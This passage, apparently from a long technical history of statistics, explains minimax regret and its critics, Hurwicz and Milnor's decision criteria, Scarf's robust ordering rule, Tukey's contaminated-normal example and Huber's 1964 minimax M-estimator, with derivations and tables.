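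Savage himself defended the regret version only as a rule of thumb. He gave the example of an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, someone offered the bet would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone in 1954 would have bet against obsolescence. Savage thought the rule reasonable when cheap observations make the largest regret small, because then nobody can complain much about the result. By 1971 he had lost even that confidence and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

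### How an unchosen act can change the choice

Regret depends on the best act available in each state, so a new act can change the regrets of the old ones. Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. Adding an act c to the first example, with a loss of 0 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, shows the effect.

| Act | Losses | Regrets without c | Regrets with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 10 and 5 |
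| b | 10.1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 | 10.1 and 0 |
| c | 0 and 20 | | 0 and 20 |

Without randomization, minimax regret selects b when c is absent and a when c is present, although it never selects c. Savage showed that such reversals can also happen with randomization. He compared them to the behavior of a customer who asks the butcher for chicken, hears that there is also goose, and takes duck.

Savage accepted that a rule with this property cannot be identifying the best act, but did not think anyone had claimed it was. He also noted that the behaviour is less odd in a group. A banquet committee that has agreed on chicken might well compromise on duck once somebody proposes goose. Manski argues that the reversal does not harm welfare. When the minimax regret act is unique, it is also admissible. This is true, but whoever draws up the list of options can still influence the choice by adding one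 that nobody will take.

According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), such reversals are very common under minimax regret. A new act can cause one only if it is strictly the best act in some state, as act c is in state 1, because any other act leaves all the regrets unchanged. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this weaker form of independence among its axioms.

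### Hurwicz's rule and Milnor's axioms

In February 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed considering the best case as well as the worst. His rule gives weight α to the smallest loss and 1 − α to the largest. The score is then 10 − 5α for a and 10.1 − 10.1α for b, so any α above 0.02 favors b and avoids a, the choice that Savage thought absurd.

Hurwicz was more interested in why anyone would look only at the best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of his theorem. It assumes that acts are ranked consistently and that an act is no worse than another if it does at least as well in every state. Swapping the payoffs of two states must make no difference. Merging two states must also make no difference if each act being compared has the same payoff in both.

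Take three states and the acts (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), where the numbers are payoffs. Each act pays the same in the last two states, and merging those states gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are equally good by exchange. The original acts are therefore equally good, and by another exchange (0, 1, 1) is as good as (0, 0, 1). Any act (0, x, 1) with x between 0 and 1 lies between these two, so it is equally good and the middle payoff never matters.

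The assumptions look harmless, but they imply that an act that pays 1 in 99 states out of 100 is no better than one that pays 1 in a single state. The example also conflicts with Wald's principle of admissibility, since (0, 1, 1) is never worse than (0, 0, 1) and is better in the second state. Anyone who keeps admissibility has to give up one of the other assumptions.

In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor compared the main criteria by the axioms they satisfy. He wrote the study as a RAND Corporation memorandum and published it in 1954. The comparison also included the old rule, usually named after Laplace, of treating all states as equally probable. Each criterion satisfies most of the axioms but violates at least one.

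| Criterion | What it gives up | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Splitting a state into identical copies should not change the ranking | With state 1 split into 51 copies, the choice moves from b to a |
| Minimax | Adding the same amount to every act's loss in one state should not change the ranking | With 10 taken off both losses in state 1, the choice moves from a to b |
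| Minimax regret | A new act should not change the ranking of the old ones | With c added, the choice moves from b to a |

Hurwicz's rule violates the same axiom as minimax. When α is above one half, it can also rank a random choice between two equally good acts below both, which violates another of Milnor's axioms.

Savage's and Chernoff's objections therefore both concern how a criterion treats unavoidable losses. The minimax criterion is affected by these losses, so it may ignore data. Regret removes them, but only by comparing each act with the others on the list. Assigning equal probabilities to the states avoids both problems, but the result then depends on how the states are described.

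The axioms do not determine which of these drawbacks to accept. In TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), the lecturer cares most about the effect of new acts and so prefers equal probabilities. Sinn also defends equal probabilities under complete ignorance, whereas Neyman rejected assuming a uniform prior as a dogma that solves no problem. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight desirable properties that no common criterion satisfies together. A refined version of minimax regret has all eight, but only in certain decision problems.

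### Many problems of the same kind

Savage thought one objection was valid even when the loss is defined as regret. The minimax estimate of a proportion p beats X/n only when p is near one half. With 100,000 observations, its advantage at p = ½ is about 0.6 percent. Savage calculated that anyone who thinks there is less than an 84 percent chance that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 should prefer X/n.

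Herbert Robbins found a more striking case in 1951, the year he reviewed Wald's book. In a test of whether a normal mean is −1 or +1, the minimax rule picks the mean with the same sign as a single reading X and is wrong with probability 0.1587. Robbins considered a statistician who faces many such problems and wants to keep the overall proportion of errors low. Deciding each one by sign is still minimax, because no rule could have an expected error rate below 0.1587 if a fair coin toss determined each mean.

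Suppose, however, that the mean is +1 in 90 percent of the problems. Deciding by sign still gives an error rate of 0.1587, which is worse than the 0.10 from declaring +1 every time without looking at the readings. A statistician who knew the proportion p of positive means would declare +1 whenever X exceeds

½ ln((1 − p)/p),

which is −1.10 for p = 0.9. The error rate is then 0.018 where the mean is +1 and 0.539 where it is −1, or 0.070 overall.

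The statistician can estimate p from the readings. Their average is close to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so adding one to the average and halving the result gives an estimate of p. With 1,000 problems, this estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.016. When p is 0.9, using the estimate in place of p gives an error rate that approaches 0.070 as the number of problems grows, which is less than half the minimax rule's 0.1587. In the worst case, when p is one half, the estimated cut-off is slightly off and the error rate is a little above 0.1587, but this excess disappears in the limit.

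The result is awkward for a defender of minimax because it requires no prior belief. The other problems supply the information that a Bayesian would take from a prior. But the improvement is in the total number of errors, and the error rate for problems with mean −1 rises from 0.1587 to 0.539. That may not matter to a factory sorting components, but it probably would to a clinic that has to answer for each patient.

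### Limited trust in a prior

In many problems, statisticians have some prior information but not enough to rely on a single distribution. Hodges and Lehmann proposed a compromise in 1952. The statistician chooses a prior π and a cap C on the maximum risk, then minimizes the average risk under π among procedures whose risk never exceeds C. A very high cap has no effect and gives the Bayes procedure, while the lowest achievable cap gives the minimax procedure.

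The inspector who has to judge a machine from one gauge illustrates the method. Suppose past records suggest the machine is in order 90 percent of the time.

| Procedure | Average risk under π | Largest risk | Worst average risk if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declare "in order" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Declare "out of order" only if the gauge fails | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.256 |
| Minimax procedure with the die | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

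The Bayes procedure never reports a faulty machine. With a cap of 0.4, the inspector follows the gauge. With a cap of 0.7, the inspector tosses a coin to choose between these two procedures, which gives an average risk of 0.16.

The last column comes from a different way of expressing doubt about the prior. Suppose the inspector thinks that the correct prior is (1 − ε)π + εq, where ε is a small fraction and q could be any distribution at all. The average risk of a procedure T is linear in the prior, so under this mixture it equals

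(1 − ε) ∫R(θ, T) dπ + ε ∫R(θ, T) dq.

Only the second term depends on q. An average cannot exceed the maximum, and q can put all its weight where the risk is at or arbitrarily near its maximum. The worst average risk over all q is therefore

(1 − ε) ∫R(θ, T) dπ + ε sup R(θ, T).

The procedure T that minimizes this expression is also the Hodges–Lehmann solution for the cap C, where C is T's largest risk. If another procedure stayed within the cap and had a lower average risk under π, it would also give the expression a lower value, which is impossible because T minimizes it. In the example, always declaring "in order" is best for ε below 1/6, following the gauge is best from there to about 0.63, and the minimax procedure is best above that.

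Both approaches leave the statistician with a number to choose. The cap is probably easier to justify, since it is in the same units as the loss and a laboratory may know how much loss it can tolerate. Few people could say whether they distrust a prior by 10 or by 20 percent. Huber's contamination neighbourhoods have the same algebraic form, but the mixture describes the distribution of the readings, not the prior.

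The mixtures (1 − ε)π + εq form one set of priors. Minimizing the worst average risk over any such set, usually written Γ, is called Γ-minimax. It gives a Bayes procedure when Γ contains a single prior and a minimax procedure when Γ contains every prior. Robbins in 1951 and I. J. Good in 1952 discussed the idea, and *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) traces it to Hurwicz in 1951. Economists call the version with utilities maxmin expected utility.

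A set of priors can also represent the opinions of several people. Armstrong (2020), in *Notes on Statistical Decision Theory with Applications to Regression for Econometrics II*, points out that a procedure with a low maximum risk has a low average risk under everyone's prior, so people who disagree can still accept it. Savage developed this interpretation in 1954. In his example, Peter is sure that 55 percent of voters supported a measure, Paul is sure that 55 percent opposed it, and they must bet jointly on the outcome. If they agree to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each believes their probability of losing the bet is about 0.0008.

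This is a better argument for minimax than one based on an imaginary contest with Nature, although Savage saw problems with it too. The rule gives an opinion the same influence whether one member of the group holds it or fifty do, and members can gain by misreporting what they believe. Peter and Paul's agreement may also be hard to enforce, since one of them will probably regret it after seeing the sample.

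### Ordering stock when only the mean and variance are known

In 1958 Herbert Scarf applied the worst-case expectation to a business decision. A retailer buys y units at a cost of c each and sells them at a price p, and unsold units are worthless. Demand D is random. The retailer knows its mean μ and standard deviation σ but not its distribution, and wants the order with the highest guaranteed expected profit. The expected profit is

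(p − c)y − p E[max(y − D, 0)],

so the worst distribution is the one with the largest expected number of unsold units.

For any number z, max(z, 0) = (|z| + z)/2. The average of |y − D| is at most the square root of the average of (y − D)², which is σ² + (y − μ)². Therefore

E[max(y − D, 0)] ≤ ½ [√(σ² + (y − μ)²) + y − μ].

The two sides are equal when demand takes just two values, at equal distances above and below y. (For very small orders the lower value would be negative, and the bound needs a correction.) Substituting the bound into the expected profit and setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives Scarf's order,

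y = μ + (σ/2) [√((p − c)/c) − √(c/(p − c))],

with a guaranteed expected profit of (p − c)μ − σ√(c(p − c)). If this amount is negative, the retailer should order nothing.

With p = 10, c = 4, μ = 100 and σ = 20, the order is about 104 units and the guaranteed expected profit is about 502. The worst distribution gives a demand of about 84 with probability 0.6 and about 124 with probability 0.4. The order exceeds mean demand whenever the price is more than twice the cost, because missed sales are then more expensive than leftover stock, so robustness does not always mean ordering less. A retailer who planned for the worst single outcome, zero demand, would never order anything.

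The guarantee costs very little if demand is normal, since the expected profit from Scarf's order is only about 0.1 below the 522.7 from the best order of about 105 units. The result is less attractive when demand varies a lot. At these prices, the retailer should order nothing under Scarf's rule once σ exceeds about 1.22 times the mean, even though a small order might be profitable under most plausible distributions. The two-point distributions that justify this caution do not realistically describe demand in most shops, and a retailer who could rule them out would have a reason to order.

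## Small departures from the normal distribution: Tukey, 1960

Scarf's retailer made no assumption about the shape of the demand distribution, whereas statisticians who analysed measurements usually assumed normal errors. They knew this was an approximation, but expected the best procedure for normal errors to be close to the best for nearly normal ones. In 1960 John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton, showed how wrong that expectation can be. His example came from an old dispute about how to measure spread.

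### Eddington and Fisher on measuring spread

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared deviation from the mean. The mean deviation is the average absolute deviation from the mean. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the mean deviation is about 0.80σ in large samples, so multiplying it by 1.25 gives another estimate of σ.

The astronomer Eddington (1914), in *Stellar Movements*, preferred the mean deviation because squaring exaggerates the effect of a few exceptional values. He admitted in a footnote that most textbooks advised the opposite. His own data gave him some reason to worry about exceptional values. For one group of about 700 stars, the normal curve predicted 3 with radial velocities between 60 and 80 km per second, but astronomers had observed 11. There were also too many slow stars and too few in between. Eddington pointed out that a mixture of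 normal distributions with different spreads would produce this pattern.

Ronald Fisher objected six years later in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation* (Fisher, 1920). If the errors are exactly normal, the standard deviation has an asymptotic variance of σ²/2, and the rescaled mean deviation has one of (π − 2)σ²/2. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.876, so the mean deviation is 12 percent less efficient and needs 14 percent more readings for the same precision. According to *Early Sample Measures of Variability* (David, 1998), Fisher also showed that once the standard deviation of a normal sample is known, no other statistic adds information about σ. In 1939 he still thought that the mean deviation's only advantage was quicker arithmetic.

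### Two readings in a thousand

Tukey supposed that a small fraction ε of the readings have three times the standard deviation of the others. Their distribution function is

F(x) = (1 − ε)Φ(x/σ) + εΦ(x/(3σ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is one member of a contamination neighbourhood of the normal distribution. Tukey asked his readers whether adding the wider population would raise or lower the mean deviation's relative efficiency of 88 percent. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, reports that he told them to think long and carefully, then turn over two pages for the answer.

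The relative efficiency rises very fast. With σ = 1, the variance of the mixture is 1 + 8ε. The precision of the standard deviation also depends on the average fourth power of the errors, which is 3(1 + 80ε). If ε is 0.01, the variance is 8 percent higher than without contamination, but the average fourth power is 80 percent higher. The precision of the mean deviation depends only on the variance and the average absolute error, √(2/π)(1 + 2ε). Formulas in Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini’s Mean Difference*, give the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation as

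¼[3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1] / [π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1].

This is 0.88 for ε = 0, 1.44 for ε = 0.01 and 2.03 for ε = 0.05. Both measures are rescaled to estimate the standard deviation of the whole mixture, not of its narrower part. *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures* (Huber, 2009) gives 0.002 < ε < 0.5 as the range in which the mean deviation is better.

Tukey's figure for the lower limit was too high. David quotes it as 0.008, as do Gerstenberger and Vogel, while Kafadar quotes it as 0.018. Huber later corrected it to 0.0018, and Gerstenberger and Vogel calculate 0.00175. The mistake made Tukey's case look weaker than it was, since fewer than two wide readings in a thousand are enough to reverse Fisher's ranking.

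Fisher's mathematics was correct, but in Huber's view he was wrong to treat the normal model as exactly true. The example does not show that the mean deviation is a good measure, though. As Hampel (1973) points out in *Robust Estimation*, it is still sensitive to small changes in the model, and better estimators exist. Gini's mean difference, the average distance between all pairs of readings, loses only 2 percent of efficiency under exact normality and becomes more efficient than the standard deviation when ε is just 0.0003.

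### The mean, the median and trimming

The effect on estimates of location is smaller but still matters. Suppose that 90 of 100 readings have standard deviation 1 and the other ten have standard deviation 3. The ninety contribute 90 to the variance of the sum, and the ten contribute 10 × 9, also 90, so a tenth of the data accounts for half of the variance. The variance of the mean is 1.8/100, compared with 1/100 if all the readings had standard deviation 1.

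The median's asymptotic variance, 1/(4f(0)²), depends only on the density at the centre. The mixture multiplies that density by 0.9 + 0.1/3, or 0.933, which raises the asymptotic variance from 1.57 to 1.80. With 10 percent contamination, the mean loses practically all of its 57 percent advantage. As David recounts, Laplace had already shown in 1818 that the median is more precise than the mean in large samples if f(0) is greater than 1/(2s), where s is the standard deviation of the whole distribution.

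Some simple compromises do better than either. A trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the readings at each end and averages the rest. A Winsorized mean instead replaces each of those extreme readings with the nearest one that trimming would keep, then averages them all. Suppose the technician's five readings of the gauge are 207, 212, 215, 221 and 320 nm above some reference point, and the last should have been 220. The mean is 235, but would have been 215 with the correct reading. Trimming one reading at each end gives 216, and Winsorizing gives 216.2.

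The next table compares asymptotic variances for the mean, the median and a mean trimmed by 6 percent at each end.

| Readings with three times the standard deviation | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.03 |
| 1 percent | 1.08 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 5 percent | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.16 |
| 10 percent | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.31 |

The trimmed mean becomes more efficient than the ordinary mean at a contamination of about 0.6 percent. Hampel notes that the trimmed mean's efficiency stays above about 95 percent as contamination rises from 0 to 10 percent, while that of the ordinary mean falls to about 70 percent.

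Tukey named Winsorizing after Charles Winsor, who had taught him to beware of extreme readings. Winsor's principle was that a wild reading's value is untrustworthy but its direction still matters. Tukey therefore expected Winsorizing to work better than dropping readings. Huber (2002) writes in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that trimming turned out, a few years later, to do exactly what Winsorizing was supposed to do. The direction of a dropped reading still affects the trimmed mean, but its distance does not. In the gauge example, changing the wild reading from 320 to 1,000 leaves the trimmed mean at 216, while changing it to 100 lowers the trimmed mean to 211 because a different set of readings survives.

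### Why a test of normality does not settle the matter

Tukey was concerned with "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", whose effects could still be large. A statistician could test the data for normality and use the mean and standard deviation only if the data pass. Tukey granted that such tests will catch gross departures, but data with smaller departures could still pass.

Most readings from the wider distribution do not look unusual, since about 68 percent of them lie within three of the narrower distribution's standard deviations of the mean. At the level of contamination where the mean deviation becomes more efficient than the standard deviation, 1,000 readings contain on average 3.3 beyond that limit, compared with 2.7 if all are normal. With 1 percent contamination, a sample of 100 has a 56 percent chance of containing no reading beyond the limit, compared with 76 percent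 under exact normality, so nobody could reliably use such a sample to tell the two cases apart.

A general test of fit, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, does no better. That test uses the largest gap between the observed and the assumed distribution functions. With 100 readings, it rejects normality at the 5 percent level only if this gap is at least about 0.136, but even 10 percent contamination moves the true distribution function by at most 0.024. Tests aimed at the tails are more sensitive and would often detect 1 percent contamination with thousands of readings, but laboratories rarely have that many readings of the same length.

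Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that the normal model is good enough. Huber adds that a model that fails may still be an adequate approximation. In a very large sample, rounding alone could cause a test to reject the model without harming the estimate. The tests measure how clearly the data depart from the model, while Tukey's example concerns how much a departure worsens the estimate.

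### How common are gross errors?

The effect of 0.2 percent contamination matters in practice because real data usually contain more than that. Huber judged that a contaminated model with between 1 and 10 percent of gross errors typically fits real data better than the normal model does. The evidence that Hampel collected supports this. Paul Olmstead put the share of "wild shots" in engineering data at about 10 percent. Cuthbert Daniel considered anything from under 1 percent to 20 percent usual for industrial data, and cited as exceptional a set of about 3,000 points in which he could find nothing wrong. A spot check of medical records in one clinic found 8 to 12 percent. In a 1966 study of seismogram readings, H. W. Freedman identified 5 percent as certainly wrong and another 2 percent as suspect.

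These figures come from reports in particular fields, some of them informal, and are not a random sample of data sets, so they do not establish that a given laboratory has 5 percent bad readings. But they are far above the 0.2 percent at which Fisher's ranking reverses, and would still exceed it if they were several times too high. Even without blunders, the tails are often longer than those of a normal distribution. Harold Jeffreys analysed nine long series of careful observations and found error distributions for which, by Hampel's calculation, the mean is only 80 to 93 percent efficient and the standard deviation 40 to 83 percent.

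The values in a long tail are not always errors, however. If a government wants to know average income, the very large incomes are part of the answer, and discounting them gives an estimate of a different quantity. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, makes the same point about farm and factory output, where the quantity of interest is the mean yield. The case for trimming is strongest when the variation comes from measuring a single quantity. It also helps that Tukey's two populations have the same centre, so the mean and the median estimate the same number.

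### Robustness as insurance

George Box introduced the word "robust" in 1953 for tests that keep their stated error rates when the data are not normal. Tests that compare means are largely robust, but the standard tests for comparing variances are not. Statisticians nevertheless used one of these variance tests as a preliminary check before comparing means. Box likened this to putting to sea in a rowing boat to find out whether conditions were calm enough for an ocean liner. He thought robustness mattered more in practice than maximum power or full efficiency.

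Box was concerned with whether a test's error rate is correct, while Tukey was concerned with how much information a procedure wastes. A procedure can have the correct error rate and still waste information. In Tukey's mixture with 10 percent contamination, the usual confidence interval for the mean still covers the true value about as often as it should in large samples, because the estimated standard error grows along with the real one. But the interval is about 17 percent longer than one based on the 6 percent trimmed mean.

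Anscombe applied similar reasoning to the old practice of discarding outliers. The astronomer Bessel had written in 1838 that he never rejected an observation merely because it was far from the others. Benjamin Peirce published the first probabilistic rule for rejection in 1852, and many others followed. The people who proposed these rules treated them as significance tests and argued about how often a rule should reject good data. Anscombe objected that a chemist who uses such a rule every day wants protection from bad readings, much as a householder wants fire insurance, and is not studying whether they occur.

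Anscombe defined the premium as the percentage increase in variance when all the readings are normal. The protection is the reduction in variance, or in mean squared error, when some readings are bad. In the table above, the 6 percent trimmed mean has a premium of about 3 percent, and with 10 percent contamination it cuts the variance by 27 percent. The median has a premium of 57 percent and gives no protection at that level of contamination. It would be worthwhile only against much worse contamination.

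Anscombe observed that householders do not need to know the exact probability of a fire if the premium is moderate and the protection good. That is a sensible reason to prefer some trimming to none, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to trim. Raising the trimming from 6 to 10 percent at each end increases the extra variance under exact normality from 3 to 6 percent, and lowers the asymptotic variance under 10 percent contamination only from 1.31 to 1.30. The better choice depends on the unknown amount of contamination and on its shape, since bad readings need not follow a normal distribution with exactly three times the usual spread.

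### The missing criterion

Tukey ended his 1960 paper by recommending the trimmed mean and the mean deviation as a "frequently useful compromise". He had not shown that they were the best compromise in any defined sense, and he came to distrust the search for a best one. In *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962), he expected little from the specific procedures of Wald's decision theory. He thought the theory's main benefit would be to make statisticians consider complete classes of procedures, from which they would then have to choose by judgement.

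Many of his colleagues wanted more than judgement. Huber recalls that around 1960 a young mathematical statistician would not have dared to submit a new procedure to a reputable journal without proving it optimal in some way. Efficiency under the normal model could not serve as the criterion, because the mean is always the most efficient estimator under that model, and efficiency under one particular mixture would only replace one doubtful model with another. In 1964 Huber supplied a criterion that covered all small departures from normality at once, which was to minimize the largest asymptotic variance over a contamination neighbourhood.

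## Huber's minimax estimator of location, 1964

Peter Huber came to statistics from topology. He was finishing a doctorate at ETH Zurich in late 1960 when two professors there, who had failed to recruit a statistician, suggested that he try the subject. He told Buja and Künsch (2008), in *A Conversation with Peter Huber*, that he prepared by reading a statistics textbook by the algebraist B. L. van der Waerden and some of the books it recommended, including Wald's from 1950. Both van der Waerden and Huber worried about the reliability of distributional assumptions, and Huber concluded that if a theory of robustness was possible, it would come "through decision theory".

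In 1961 Huber went to Berkeley, where he read Tukey's paper on contaminated distributions. About a year later he found estimators with a minimax property in large samples, and he published the result in 1964. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, regards the 1964 paper as the founding work of robustness theory because it gave the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of an approximately valid model.

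### Estimates that minimize a sum

The sample mean is the value T that minimizes the sum of (xᵢ − T)². Huber asked whether minimizing some other function of the errors would give a more robust estimate. He considered every estimate that minimizes

Σ ρ(xᵢ − T)

for some function ρ, and called these M-estimators. Taking ρ(x) = x²/2 gives the mean and ρ(x) = |x| gives the median. If the errors have density f, then ρ = −log f gives the maximum likelihood estimate.

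Here the function ρ only defines the estimate. Judging how good the estimate is requires a separate criterion, even though ρ looks like a loss function. Huber noted that Gauss knew he had chosen squares and normal errors mainly because they made the calculations easy, and that later statisticians often forgot this.

When ρ is convex and has derivative ψ, the estimate T solves Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0. The value ψ(x) measures how hard a reading at distance x pulls on the estimate. For the mean, ψ(x) = x, so the pull grows with distance. For the median, every reading pulls equally hard at any distance.

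The asymptotic variance follows from a short calculation. Suppose the errors are symmetric around zero and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x), so that the pulls average to zero at the true centre θ. In a large sample T is close to θ, and a first-order expansion gives

0 ≈ Σ ψ(xᵢ − θ) − (T − θ) Σ ψ′(xᵢ − θ).

Solving for T − θ and multiplying by √n gives a sum with variance E(ψ²), divided by a quantity that approaches E(ψ′). The asymptotic variance under error distribution F is therefore

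V(ψ, F) = E_F(ψ²) / [E_F(ψ′)]².

For the mean, V is the variance of a single reading. For the median, ψ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so E(ψ²) is 1, E(ψ′) is 2f(0), and V is 1/(4f(0)²).

### The largest variance as the criterion

Huber assumed that the errors follow a distribution

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, ε is a known fraction and H is any symmetric distribution. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, describe his problem as a game in which the statistician chooses ψ, Nature chooses H, and the statistician pays V(ψ, F).

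Assuming that F is symmetric defines θ as its centre and rules out the bias that one-sided contamination would cause. This is a strong assumption, because gross errors in a laboratory may well fall mostly on one side.

Huber used the asymptotic variance, although a reader of Wald might have expected the actual variance for a given sample size. He gave two reasons, one of which is that the actual variance depends too much on the extreme tails of H. Suppose the technician takes five readings, ε is 0.05, and the bad readings lie at a distance A on either side of the true length. In about 3 samples out of 10,000, at least three readings fall at the same extreme, and the median is then off by A. Its variance is therefore at least 0.0003A², which grows without limit as A increases. The variance of any estimator that always lies within the range of the readings is also unbounded, because all the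 readings might be bad.

Huber's other reason was that users mostly care about the central part of an estimator's distribution, which determines confidence intervals at the usual levels. He argued that the asymptotic variance describes this part better than the actual variance does, even in moderate samples. Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows how well the estimator performs with ten readings. Huber later developed a separate theory for small samples.

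Under the asymptotic criterion, the variance of the mean still has no upper bound, because it equals 1 − ε plus ε times the variance of H, which can be arbitrarily large. Contamination can increase the median's asymptotic variance only by lowering the density at the centre, which cannot fall below 1 − ε times the normal density there. The median's largest asymptotic variance is therefore π/(2(1 − ε)²), or 1.74 for ε = 0.05.

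### The least informative distribution

The solution is easiest to find if we suppose that Nature moves first. If the statistician knew F, with density f, the best choice would be the maximum likelihood estimate, which has ψ = −f′/f and asymptotic variance 1/I(F), where I(F) is the Fisher information. Nature should therefore choose the F with the smallest Fisher information.

I(F) is the average squared slope of log f. The slope of the normal log density is −x, so it gets steeper with distance from the centre. Nature can add probability to the density (1 − ε)φ, where φ is the normal density, but cannot take any away. It reduces the information most by adding probability in the tails, where the slope is steepest, and adding just enough to keep the slope from exceeding some value k. This suggests the density

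f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,

f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k) e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k.

It has a normal centre and exponential tails. Beyond k, it exceeds (1 − ε)φ(x) by a factor of e^((|x| − k)²/2), so the added probability is never negative. The total probability must be 1, and this condition determines k:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

The maximum likelihood estimate for f₀ has

ψ₀(x) = max(−k, min(k, x)).

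A reading within k of the estimate pulls on it in proportion to its distance, as it would on the mean, while a reading farther away pulls with constant strength k, as it would on the median. The corresponding ρ is x²/2 for |x| ≤ k and k|x| − k²/2 for larger |x|. As ε approaches 0, k grows without limit and the estimate becomes the mean, and as ε approaches 1, k shrinks to zero and the estimate becomes the median.

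### Proving that neither side can do better

To show that ψ₀ and F₀, the distribution with density f₀, form a saddle point, one has to prove that

V(ψ₀, F) ≤ V(ψ₀, F₀) ≤ V(ψ, F₀)

for every allowed F and every ψ. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, bounds the numerator and denominator of V separately to find Nature's best reply to ψ₀. Because ψ₀ never exceeds k in size, contamination adds at most εk² to the numerator. Because ψ₀′ is never negative, contamination cannot reduce the denominator below its value from the good readings alone. Therefore

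V(ψ₀, F) ≤ [(1 − ε)E_Φ(ψ₀²) + εk²] / [(1 − ε)E_Φ(ψ₀′)]².

The two sides are equal whenever all the contamination lies outside [−k, k], where ψ₀² equals k² and ψ₀′ is zero. F₀ meets this condition, so no distribution in the class gives ψ₀ a larger asymptotic variance than F₀ does.

The statistician cannot improve on ψ₀ against F₀ either. Integration by parts turns E(ψ′) under F₀ into E(ψψ₀), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

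[E(ψψ₀)]² ≤ E(ψ²) E(ψ₀²).

Since E(ψ₀²) under F₀ is I(F₀), every ψ has a V(ψ, F₀) of at least 1/I(F₀), and ψ₀ attains this bound. It also follows that F₀ has the least information of any allowed distribution, because for any allowed F, 1/I(F) is at most V(ψ₀, F), which is at most 1/I(F₀).

The guaranteed variance has a simple form,

1/I(F₀) = 1 / [(1 − ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k))].

The denominator is the probability that a reading is good and lies within k of the centre.

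This proof compares M-estimators only with each other, but Huber showed that ψ₀ is also the most robust choice among all estimators that shift by the same amount when the data are shifted. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) similarly uses the smallest Fisher information in a set of corrupted distributions to bound how precise any location estimator can be.

### Why the worst tails are light

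The exponential tails surprised Huber, who had expected much heavier ones. But very wild readings are easy to recognize. If 5 percent of the readings are bad and all lie a thousand standard deviations away, a statistician who knows this can discard them and average the rest, with an asymptotic variance of 1/0.95, or 1.053. When the errors follow f₀, no estimator can have an asymptotic variance below 1.256.

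The bad readings in f₀ do more damage because many of them look like good ones. With ε = 0.05, they all lie more than 1.4 standard deviations from the centre, but about 60 percent of them are within three standard deviations, and only about 3 percent are beyond five.

Heavier tails would also change the statistician's best reply. For the Cauchy density, 1/(π(1 + x²)), the maximum likelihood ψ is 2x/(1 + x²), which falls back towards zero for distant readings, so they hardly count. Huber's ψ₀ does not fall back, and its asymptotic variance is still 1.256 when the bad readings are a thousand standard deviations away, although 1.053 is achievable. The minimax criterion ranks estimators only by their largest variance, so doing better against contamination that is easy to detect does not improve an estimator's ranking.

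Some critics objected to f₀ because Huber had pieced it together from two formulas. He told Buja and Künsch that this was an "unworthy objection" if the distribution was realistic, and that least favourable distributions had often turned out to be closer to real data than the normal distribution. A laboratory could plausibly have errors much like f₀, whereas the two-point demand distribution that justified Scarf's stock order was a mathematical extreme.

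### What the guarantee costs

The next table gives the solution for three levels of contamination. The variances are asymptotic, and the mean has a variance of 1 when every reading is normal.

| ε | k | Largest variance, Huber's estimator | Largest variance, median | Huber's estimator if all readings are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.945 | 1.065 | 1.60 | 1.012 |
| 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.256 | 1.74 | 1.047 |
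| 0.10 | 1.140 | 1.490 | 1.94 | 1.081 |

For ε = 0.05, Huber's estimator has a variance 4.7 percent higher than the mean's when all the readings are normal, an increase that is the premium in Anscombe's terms. Its variance is at most 1.256 whatever the bad readings are like, as long as they are symmetric. To guarantee the same precision with the median, a laboratory would need 39 percent more readings. In Tukey's mixture, where 5 percent of the readings have three times the standard deviation, Huber's estimator has a variance of 1.17, below the limit.

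A formula in *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel’s Problem)*, a set of lecture notes, makes it easier to see why k should be neither large nor small. For any non-decreasing ψ that levels off at a height ψ(∞), the largest variance is

V(ψ, Φ)/(1 − ε) + [ε/(1 − ε)²] × [ψ(∞)/E_Φ(ψ′)]².

The term with V(ψ, Φ) reflects efficiency under normal errors, and the other term reflects the strongest pull a bad reading can have. With ε = 0.05, their sum is 1.10 + 0.15 for k = 1.40, 1.05 + 0.50 for k = 3, and 1.65 + 0.09 for the median. The estimate with k = 3 is almost fully efficient for normal data but too exposed to bad readings. The median limits the pull of bad readings more than any other M-estimator, but it uses too little of the information in the good ones.

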